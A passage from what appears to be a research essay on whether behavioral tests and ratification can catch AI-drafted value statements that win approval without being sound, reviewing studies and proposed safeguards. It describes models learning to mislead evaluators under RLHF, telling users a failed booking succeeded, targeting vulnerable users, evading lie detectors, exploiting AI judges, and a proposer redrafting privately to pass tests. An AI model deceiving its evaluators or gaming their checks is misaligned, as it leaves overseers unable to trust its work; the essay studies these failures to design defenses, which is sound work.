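The two sides also differ over cost. Filtering is expensive if each failure means discarding a trained model, and a company may lose patience after a few failures. A proposal takes almost no work to write, so testing drafts mainly uses the evaluators' time. If each round includes a month's delay, five or six rounds take about half a year, though organizers with enough evaluators could test several ideas at once.

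The reply recommends using a good test to find out which methods produce bad results, and then dropping those methods. Organizers could try two sets of instructions for the proposer, test a batch of throwaway drafts from each, and keep the better instructions. With the error rates in MacDermott's example,

share that pass = 0.1 + 0.8 × share that are sound

so a pass rate of 18 percent implies that 10 percent of the drafts are sound, and a pass rate of 34 percent implies 30 percent. This works only if both sets of instructions lead to the same error rates. Instructions that encouraged vagueness would raise the pass rate as well.

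MacDermott's warning seems to fit these four tests better than the reply does. A few changes of wording may be enough to turn a failure into a pass, so the tests are easy to evade in his sense. Three of them also don't help the proposer find a flaw, so there is little reason to expect that training on their results would produce many more sound proposals. The reply is still right that filtering and training differ by degree, and the repair calculation shows how acting on results can sometimes work better than starting again.

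### When filtering fails too

Alice's method works because the strangers haven't prepared for her question. If they had all learned a few hundred French phrases in the hope of meeting someone like her, she would do little better than Bob. Filtering has the same weakness when the proposer anticipates the test.

Suppose that sound proposals still pass 90 percent of the time and one proposal in ten is still sound. If unsound proposals pass 30 percent of the time instead of 10, only 25 percent of the proposals that pass are sound, down from 50. If unsound proposals pass 50 percent of the time, the figure is 17 percent. If they pass 85 percent of the time, the rate for refined persuasion in the earlier calculations, it is just under 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected without filtering.

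A proposer could reach such rates by redrafting before anyone sees its work. Suppose it can predict how the evaluators would respond, writes up to 30 versions of each idea, and submits one that it expects to pass. The organizers would see only one draft and one pass, so they would calculate a 50 percent chance that the proposal is sound, when the right figure is close to the 10 percent for 30 attempts. Discarding failed proposals wouldn't help, because the proposer would prepare the next idea the same way.

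A test can also weaken without any such effort by the author. Iyengar tested incorrect programs from 17 models with the standard checks for a set of programming tasks. Incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that a program that passed was more likely to be correct if a stronger model had written it, because stronger models write correct programs more often. A more capable proposer would probably also write unsound drafts that are more convincing, but it would not necessarily write sound drafts more often.

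Organizers therefore can't assume that a false-pass rate measured with last year's proposer still applies. If a test gives a score, raising the pass mark might compensate for a change of proposer. Iyengar found that this can work on math problems. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 automated graders passed wrong answers from the stronger of two models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. When each model had its own cutoff, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. To set a cutoff that way, the organizers would need drafts from the new proposer that they already knew to be sound.

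## What happened when models were trained against human or automated judges?

The case against training on a test depends on the prediction that a model will learn to pass without having the qualities the test is meant to measure. Researchers have tested this prediction by training models against human ratings, simulated audiences, AI judges and lie detectors. None of these experiments had a model draft values, but most used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could see when a model's scores rose without its work improving.

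### Approval without accuracy

The first direct evidence from people came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train models on people's ratings. Having people rate every practice answer would cost too much, so developers usually build an automatic scorer that imitates human ratings and train the model to score highly on it. Wen and colleagues did this, then had people judge the results.

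In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the output they were judging came from the model before or after training.

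The researchers ran the reading task with two scorers. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general scorer | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific scorer | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
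| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

These figures limit how strongly an evaluator's approval could indicate that an answer was correct. On the reading task with the task-specific scorer, even if evaluators had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been at most 1 / 0.410, or about 2.4, before training and 1 / 0.651, or about 1.5, afterwards. An organizer who relied on a ratio measured on the untrained model would have put too much trust in the trained one.

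Wen and colleagues also trained models with a scorer that knew the right answers. These models answered correctly more often, and false approvals rose much less than with the imitation scorers. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding what people tend to approve, and that this kind of training doesn't always make wrong answers more convincing.

The researchers then tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The new probe did little better than guessing on the models in this study. Detecting a planted flaw may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect one that arose from ordinary training.

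### A fault in the experiment

Other researchers have since cast doubt on part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions were unanswerable. The scorer did not receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scorer could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they reran the original setup, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

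They then gave both the model and the scorer the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the scores went up. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the scores rose. So the original decline may also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

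Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they think the effect reported in the original study is probably much inflated.

The original researchers told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a weak defense of a study presented as ordinary training, because a developer could have supplied the passage. The defense is stronger for value proposals, where the missing passage would be an account of how people fare after living under a clause for years, which nobody has. Like the scorer that saw only the argument, evaluators of the guided-reflection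 clause have to judge without the information they need.

The comparison is limited because the model in the faulty setup usually lacked the information too. A capable proposer might have a fair idea of what a clause would do, and could learn to write sound clauses if it were rewarded for them. Approval alone would provide that reward only when evaluators could tell sound clauses from unsound ones.

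### Training on what an audience likes

Companies can also train models directly on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained repeatedly on feedback from simulated users. The model initially behaved well in almost every case. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed and the user couldn't see the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

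In another task, users described a personal problem to the model as they might to a therapist. The researchers made only some of the users likely to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in this model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on such tests but did not reduce the harmful behavior much.

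If 2 percent of a 500-person panel were affected, that would be only ten people, and the average approval rate would barely change. However, a proposer that submits one text to everyone can't tailor it to each reader. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid raters, whom a model usually knows nothing about. The danger grows if the proposer answers evaluators' questions one at a time and learns about them as it does so.

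Williams and colleagues also tried an automated veto, in which a second AI model removed harmful conversations before the first model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best, and in some cases the veto led to subtler manipulation. It worked better on open encouragement of harmful behavior than on the bookings, where the harm was harder to see in the text.

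The veto discarded failures, but the model kept learning from whatever passed, including borderline conversations, so over many rounds the veto became part of what the model was training against. This differs from filtering that starts again from a fresh idea. Organizers could make the same mistake by discarding every failed draft and then giving the approved ones to the next proposer as examples.

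An experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to propose-and-ratify. Two small models wrote campaign statements from real candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities chose between pairs of statements, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. After training, one model beat its untrained version in 54.9 percent of contests. The share of its statements that an AI checker flagged for disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, and the share flagged for populist rhetoric rose from 23.0 to 25.0 percent.

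El and Zou ran the same kind of training on sales pitches and social media posts. Across the three tasks, misleading or harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, usually from a low starting point. The exception was one model's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

Shown pairs of sales pitches, real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. Yet the share of that model's pitches that the checker flagged as misrepresenting the product had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. False claims therefore can't explain much of the model's lead. Most of its extra appeal must have come from pitches that the checker considered accurate, which would have given a critic who checked only facts little to object to.

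Training on human feedback can also make models vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On political questions, it also raised the use of weasel words by about 9.8 percent and empty rhetoric by about 6.1 percent. A proposer with those habits would be more likely to write "protect people from harmful information" without defining "harmful."

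### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

The delay test relies on people judging better later on. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given after an outcome. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' details. The researchers recorded how satisfied the shoppers were and how good their purchases were. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's main requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

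When the evaluator rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. In the other version, the evaluator rated the chatbot only after seeing another AI model's simulation of what would happen after the purchase. Satisfaction and true value then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K. In a study with real people, this version also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

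Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on the television itself, so exaggerating doesn't help. This works even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

Evaluators who reread a clause after four weeks may think more clearly, but they have learned nothing new about its effects and are still predicting them. Training a proposer on their second vote would reward drafts that still appeal to them a month later. A year's trial in a few hundred households would give them outcomes to judge.

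Collecting ratings after the outcome removes the reward for raising false expectations, but it could still reward a proposal for changing the people who rate it. Unlike a television, which can't change what its owner wants from a television, the sisters' clause could change what the sisters think is fair.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training a model against a lie detector sometimes makes the model honest. They built about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an assistant knows from a log that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

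Their detector was also a probe, so it was not a behavioral test. They used it to help simulated raters who liked deceptive answers unless they knew about the deception. Whenever the detector flagged an answer, a more expensive reviewer who could recognize a lie checked it. The resulting rewards were:

- **Undetected lie:** 2
- **Truth:** 1
- **Detected lie:** −1

If the detector catches a share *t* of all lies, and the model can't tell which ones it will catch, the average reward for lying is

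2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

If a detector catches a fraction *t* of lies, lying earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only when *t* is below one third, so a detector that caught 40 percent of lies should be good enough. But with one training method, detectors that caught less than about 70 percent led to models that gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. Those models had learned to produce mainly the kinds of lies that the detector missed, so their average reward for lying was much closer to the 2 points for an undetected lie than this calculation predicts.

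One of three things that determined whether training produced honest models was the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it caught. Models trained with detectors that caught more than about 90 percent of lies were mostly honest. A sensitive detector lowers the average reward for lying and leaves few examples of successful lies. The method used a second model to learn what the raters rewarded, and with so few examples, that model could not learn what distinguished the undetected lies. When Cundy and Gleave gave the second model better information, training needed a more sensitive detector to produce honesty. But to catch more than 99 percent of lies, this detector had to flag over 10 percent of truthful answers.

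Another factor was how firmly training tied the model to its starting point. Developers often subtract a penalty for changes in behavior:

score = reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An undetected lie earned only one point more than the truth, so a large enough penalty could outweigh the gain from adopting a new way of lying. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, increasing β brought the share of deceptive answers down toward zero. This helps only if the starting model is honest. A proposer that already writes to please its evaluators would be tied to that habit instead.

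The amount of exploration also mattered. In the method that produced the most deceptive models, the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from their scores, so it could find out by trial and error which lies worked. The other method used a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model never tried answers of its own. It could learn that raters sometimes preferred lies, but it had little chance to learn which lies escaped detection. With detectors of realistic sensitivity, models trained this way gave deceptive answers less than 25 percent of the time.

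Restricting exploration also usually makes models somewhat less capable. Cundy and Gleave are unsure how their results would change with model size. Detectors became more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. They found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

In a 2025 experiment that Cundy and Gleave discuss, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and penalized plans to cheat. The reasoning changed in ways that avoided the penalty. But training against a monitor can also improve behavior, as earlier experiments with continuously updated detectors showed. The outcome seems to depend on how hard it is to evade the monitor compared with behaving well.

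### An accurate judge can still be easy to exploit

An AI judge's accuracy on existing drafts may be a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, though organizers would probably use that accuracy to choose one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using different AI judges to decide which answers were correct. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three.

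What mattered was how often training would reward a particular flaw at the start:

exposure = how often the model produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose 20 percent of a proposer's drafts are vague and a judge accepts 60 percent of those. Another flaw appears in 1 percent of drafts, and the judge accepts 95 percent of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, the judge would accept 120 vague ones and about 10 with the other flaw. Training would probably reinforce vagueness first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a judge, the flaw with the highest exposure came first every time, while the flaw with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

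Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the model beforehand because it almost never produced them by itself. Without this step, the model did not learn to exploit the judge in any of the runs they tried. This supports the objection that an unsound proposal does no harm if nothing leads the proposer to write it. The result is less reassuring about vagueness and flattering ideas, which models already produce.

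The model exploited judges only on problems it could rarely solve honestly. On easy problems, correct answers earned most of the rewards, so a flawed answer that the judge accepted had little advantage. On hard problems, it might be the only answer in its group to earn any reward. For value proposals, a hard problem may be a subject on which people disagree so much that a candid draft almost never passes. Training on approval would then mostly reinforce drafts that hid the disagreement.

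Models may learn to fool even a more careful judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained to please an AI judge that reasoned before scoring could learn to fool stronger judges that had not scored it during training. The study used open-ended requests with no answer key, such as creative writing, so it is one of the closer parallels to drafting values. When the training judge didn't reason before scoring, the model's scores from that judge kept rising while a stronger judge rated it lower and lower. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

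### What carries over to value proposals?

The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a judge's error rate can change once a model trains on its verdicts. This happened with several kinds of judge, including humans in the study by Wen and colleagues, although flaws in that study make the size of the change uncertain. Training also improved the work when the rewards depended on something the model couldn't get around through persuasion, such as the right answer or the outcome of a purchase.

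Cundy and Gleave's rewards show what might happen if organizers trained a proposer on the four tests. Suppose an unsound draft that passes earns 2 points because people like it so much, a sound draft that passes earns 1, and any draft that fails earns −1. Under the invented pass rates from the earlier cases, with independent tests, about 66 percent of sound drafts pass all four tests, compared with 52 percent of refined unsound drafts and less than 1 percent of crude ones. The average rewards are:

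| Kind of draft | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Sound | 0.31 |
| Unsound, refined persuasion | 0.57 |
| Unsound, crude persuasion | −0.98 |

Training would teach the proposer to prefer sound drafts to crudely persuasive ones, but to prefer drafts with more refined persuasion over both. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiments, a truthful answer still earned its point when the detector flagged it, because the expensive reviewer recognized it as true. Organizers have no reviewer who can recognize a sound draft that fails their tests, so they would sometimes penalize the proposer for good work.

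The damage is also harder to notice without an answer key. Wen and colleagues had one and could count the wrong answers that evaluators approved, but organizers would see only a rising approval rate.

The models in these experiments were small. Most had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest, which Williams and colleagues used to check their results, had 27 billion. More capable models may be better at finding flaws in a judge, but they can also do more tasks honestly, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces the reward for exploiting a judge. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a leading model drafting values. Many of the judges and users were also simulated, and a tactic that works on a simulated voter may not work on a person.

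No experiment has trained a proposer against reframing, delay, critique and blind panels together, or against any one of them on value proposals. The combination might be harder to exploit than a single judge, since a draft would have to pass all four tests. But all four measure approval, and Liu and colleagues' model did well with judges it had never trained against. A proposer trained only on a blind panel's votes might therefore also do better on the other three tests without writing sounder drafts.

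## Which changes would keep the tests informative?

If training on a test's results teaches a proposer to pass, organizers could use a held-out test, whose results never reach the proposer or its training. In the strictest version, they would use the test only once, just before adopting a draft. But if the draft fails, they will want to use the test again, and by then the proposer will know at least that the draft wasn't good enough.

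### Rationing a held-out test

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they check ideas repeatedly against reserved data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues randomly generated data with 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50 percent of the time. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most closely related to the labels, after confirming each relationship on the reserved data. The resulting predictor appeared to be right more than 63 percent of the time on that same data.

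Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the reserved data:

1. The analyst asks how well an idea works, and the program measures it on both the open data and the reserved data.
2. If the two figures roughly agree, the program returns the open figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the reserved data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the reserved figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
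4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out exactly where it lies. On the random data, this gave a valid estimate, accurate to within about 4 points. The amount of reserved data needed grows roughly as

n ∝ ln(m) × √B / τ²

where *m* is the number of questions, *B* is the budget and τ is the error that the analyst will tolerate. Questions are therefore cheap as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

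Organizers could copy this with two panels. They would show the proposer the open panel's results in full and usually tell it only that the reserved panel agreed.

A stricter version returns only a yes or no. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small AI model suggest up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and always judged them on the same reserved data. With existing methods, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The figure fell to zero when the model learned only which change, if any, was accepted, and each acceptance required enough evidence. The final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

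The evidence required rises steeply, because every yes or no tells the model something. If organizers want at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a false improvement, and consider one draft per round, the error they can allow in round *t* after *p* acceptances is

0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways those acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. That is 1 in 80 in the first round, but about 1 in 950,000 in the tenth round after two acceptances. Suppose 500 evaluators judge both the current text and a new draft, and a fifth of them would approve one but not the other. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain in approval that organizers could reliably detect would rise from about 6 points to about 11.

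Organizers should also report one combined verdict instead of four separate test results, because it gives a proposer much less information to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four public AI benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and building a final entry from the feedback. When they received feedback only on entries that set a new overall record, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49 percent of trials. This rose to 95 percent when they received feedback on every entry that no earlier one had beaten on every measure.

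Keeping a test secret does not help if the model being tested can guess it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write programs for graphics chips, kept whichever program ran fastest on a few known settings, and then tried the winners on a hidden one. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to the hidden setting. Hardware limits explained two of these failures, and nobody had told the models to cheat. For three tasks, the instructions had accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and some winners contained code written specifically for it. That code disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure.

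A proposer can guess a list of four behavioral tests just as easily. Organizers would do better to vary something the proposer can't list in advance, such as which real disputes evaluators must settle under the clause.

### Why people are harder to ration than data

Reusing a row of data doesn't change it, but a person who has read nine drafts judges the tenth differently, perhaps because they are tired or have picked up the proposer's vocabulary. Organizers therefore need new evaluators for every round, so ten rounds with 500 people would take 5,000. Evaluators also discuss the test online, where a later proposer may read their posts, and nobody can add noise to those posts the way a program can add noise to a number.

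The reusable holdout guarantees only that a result from the sample is close to the result for the whole population. For value proposals, this means the panel's approval rate would be close to everyone's approval rate. If nearly everyone likes the guided-reflection clause, nearly everyone on a perfectly protected panel will too. Rationing therefore protects against a proposer that has learned the quirks of particular evaluators, but not against one that wins approval by understanding people in general.

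### Limiting what the proposer can say

Organizers could cap the proposer's case for a draft at 300 words, let it answer questions only once a day, or have someone else write a plain summary. The best evidence for such limits comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' debating experiments, where AI persuaders lost their lead over coached debaters when limited to human length and speed. Even then, they matched people who included world champions, so a limited proposer could still be very persuasive.

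These limits depend on persuasion coming mainly from volume. A proposer with room for three facts instead of 37 can still choose the three that its readers will find most convincing, and one that understands its readers better will make better choices. The cap should apply only to the case for the proposal, not to the proposal itself, because a 50-word limit on clauses would favor "protect people from harmful information" over a rival that explains who decides what is harmful.

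When someone independent summarizes a draft, the summary reflects the summarizer's choice of emphasis instead of the proposer's. Two summaries by people who disagree about the draft would let readers see the difference. Requiring short explanations does the most harm to sound drafts that are hard to explain.

### Searching less

Organizers could accept the first draft that meets a modest standard instead of holding a large contest between drafts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* compared this choice to two ways of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Every teacher has a reason to teach to the test if pay rises with each point. With a single bonus for reaching a fixed mark, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to reach it honestly, though weak teachers will still be tempted.

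Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a more precise compromise called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It begins with a base distribution, a source of options whose ordinary mistakes people can live with, such as the actions a person might take. The quantilizer sorts these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if hidden costs are never negative,

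expected cost ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

Suppose that one draft in 1,000 is a disaster that evaluators love, and that such a draft always gets the top score.

| How organizers choose | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|
| One draft at random | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10 percent | at most 1% |
| At random from the top 1 percent | at most 10% |
| Best of 100 | 10% |
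| Best of 1,000 | 63% |
| Best of 5,000 | 99% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Someone who searched the heap as hard as possible for an extreme apple might be choosing among only bad ones.

Limiting optimization this way lowers the quality of the chosen draft. In the earlier example, where scores follow a bell curve and combine merit and presentation equally, a draft from the top 10 percent scores about 1.75 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. Organizers would give up about 30 percent of the gain in merit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limited optimization will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard for AI systems in general. The objection is weaker here, because a company adopts a statement of values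 only occasionally and can accept one that is slightly less polished.

The harder requirement is a trustworthy base distribution. If a proposer trained on people's ratings writes appealing but unsound drafts a fifth of the time, the top tenth could consist entirely of them, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Drafts by people, or by a model that only imitates human writers, would be safer. But the organizers would then get a draft only as good as a good human one, and would lose much of the benefit of a proposer more capable than people.

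*when to use quantilization* explains that no method has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization if options can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden benefits can also be enormous, the guarantee fails, because large benefits and large losses may cancel out in the base distribution and the selection may keep only the losses. Copying the base distribution is then the only safe method. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition would matter here too, because if an approved text helps train the next proposer, the next round may start from a worse source of drafts, and the factor of 1/*q* applies again.

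None of this restrains a proposer that searches privately before it submits. Where organizers control the number of drafts, Gui and colleagues offer a way to set it. They take tasks with known answers, use half to see whether the highest scorers are worse than average, choose a cap on that basis, and check it on the other half. The safe number can change a lot with what the grader sees. When one automated grader saw mathematics answers without the questions, the best number of drafts fell from 64 to 4. The format seemed to be as much the cause as the missing information, since the failure disappeared when the grader saw a placeholder in place of the question.

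### Proposers with opposed aims

Having rival proposers would give each one less power over which acceptable drafts people see, because a rival can submit a draft that another left out. Rivals can also criticize each other's drafts, as in debate, and a rival with different aims has a reason to look for flaws that a copy of the proposer might ignore.

Organizers need to choose the proposers' aims carefully. In the earlier example about overruling people, proposers committed to drafts A (never) and C (to prevent serious regret) would have no reason to offer the compromise, B, although most evaluators would prefer it to either. If organizers instead reward each proposer for winning votes, both may move toward B, but both also have a reason to write something vague enough to please everyone. It would be safer to reward a rival for pointing out flaws that someone later confirms.

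Rivals with opposed aims can still share blind spots. Suppose three rivals would each miss a given flaw 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If a shared blind spot accounted for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all three would miss it about 20 percent of the time. Leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes a similar result for automated scorers: combining several reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it.

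The evaluators also have more to read and must still decide who is right. Rivals help most with flaws that are hard to find but easy to recognize, like the problem with the guide.

### Planting flaws to measure the catch rate

To measure how much each change helps, organizers could use the deliberately flawed drafts suggested earlier. If they plant 50 and the tests catch 40, the catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error from about 67 to 89 percent. If sound drafts pass 90 percent of the time, a sound draft is about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, though given that margin of error the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 8. The 90 percent figure is hard to measure because organizers would also need drafts known to be sound.

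Evaluators must not be able to recognize the planted drafts, and most of what they read should be genuine, or they will read more carefully than usual. Organizers must also make sure that nobody adopts a planted draft. They would have to guard the collection of planted drafts too, because texts known to fool people would be useful to anyone who wanted to fool them.

AI auditors already use this method on models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 worrying habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then tried to discover each habit. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit, so a catch rate partly measures the planting method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training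 against confession made auditing harder.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether results on planted habits carry over to habits that arise naturally. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the probe did little better than guessing on flaws that arose in ordinary training, which suggests that such results sometimes don't carry over.

Differences between planted and natural flaws can badly mislead organizers. Suppose the tests catch 95 percent of the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant, but a quarter of unsound drafts have some other kind, which the tests catch only 15 percent of the time. Unsound drafts would then pass 25 percent of the time, while organizers would estimate 5 percent from the planted flaws. They would calculate a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 3.6, and 85 percent of the unsound drafts that passed would have a kind of flaw that nobody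 had planted.

Organizers could ask a more capable model to write the flawed drafts. A draft is a useful addition if the model can explain its flaw so that people see the problem. Otherwise, the organizers have only the model's claim that the draft is flawed. Tests with planted flaws therefore can't measure performance on flaws that nobody can explain, which probably become more common as the capability gap widens.

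### Looking inside the proposer

Behavioral tests don't examine the proposer, the model that wrote the draft. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a good outcome and a faked one involve different mechanisms inside a model that predicts them, even when the outcomes look identical from outside. Organizers might therefore examine which internal computations lead the proposer to predict approval for simple clauses that people fully understand. If different computations led it to predict approval for a new draft, organizers would have reason to be suspicious of that draft, even if nobody understood it.

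The Alignment Research Center points out that if no efficient method can tell the mechanisms apart, interpretability in general can't solve the problem either, however well people understand the rest of the model. One fallback is to make measurements so robust that an AI could corrupt them only deliberately, and then look for signs that it is trying to.

The method might miss the guided-reflection clause. People approve of this clause because they like considered choices, which is also why they approve of many sound clauses, so the proposer might predict its approval the same way it predicts theirs. The method looks better suited to catching a draft built around a trick than one that is merely appealing and wrong.

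ARC is now working on the theory of formal explanations for what neural networks do. In *returning to arc*, its executive director called using such explanations to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet". The talk *Low probability estimation* describes one possible use, estimating the chance of very rare outputs. Methods that examined a model's internals did this better than sampling. The team now conjectures that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method based on the model's structure can estimate at least as well. If this held for large models, organizers might learn how often a proposer writes a very rare draft, even one in a billion, without reading a billion drafts. So far the theory concerns simple networks with random weights.

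Probes are much closer to practical use. The simplest kind in *Telling FIBS* (2026) calculates

score = w · h / κ + b

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one layer, κ is its typical size, and training on labeled transcripts sets *w* and *b*. The study's probes read six layers, and it reports that they detected sabotage as well as deception that the model never put into words. But training had taught them to recognize falsehood, and a clause can mislead people without containing any.

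Other results from 2026 disagree about how much internal evidence adds:

- *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed concepts inside models and often found substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs had shown little.
- *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert. Internal features linked to them were about 5 to 22 times as active as in control answers, and suppressing those features stopped the behavior.
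- *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow hidden decision rules. When a model explained its rule truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal method. Internal access helped only if the method isolated the features that drove the decision.
- In *AuditBench*, internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that needed no internal access.

A probe may remain accurate after the proposer changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate on two successors of the model they were trained on, in all four model families studied. However, the alarm threshold did not transfer between sets of prompts, and on one set the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe that makes such errors might reject a candid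 clause for mentioning the harms the clause is meant to prevent.

Suppose a probe flags a popular draft, but nobody can find anything wrong with the text. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade the relevant people to take costly action, even if the method has strong support. They would want behavior they could understand for themselves. Redwood Research still considers internal methods useful, especially for finding that behavior. If a probe responded strongly to the words "guided by the assistant", for example, a critic would know where to look and could build the example of the nurse, which evaluators could judge without trusting the probe.

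Redwood Research warns that people who search hard enough might be able to make any model look misaligned. Outside organizers would need the company to give them access to its model and to keep the probe out of the proposer's training.

### Approval that expires

Provisional ratification limits the harm from a false pass, whereas the earlier changes are meant to make one less likely. Evaluators approve a text for a fixed term, as legislatures do with sunset clauses, and the previous text returns unless a later vote renews the new one.

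If each yearly review catches an unsound text with probability *r*, the text stays in force for 1/*r* years on average. The expected harm is therefore

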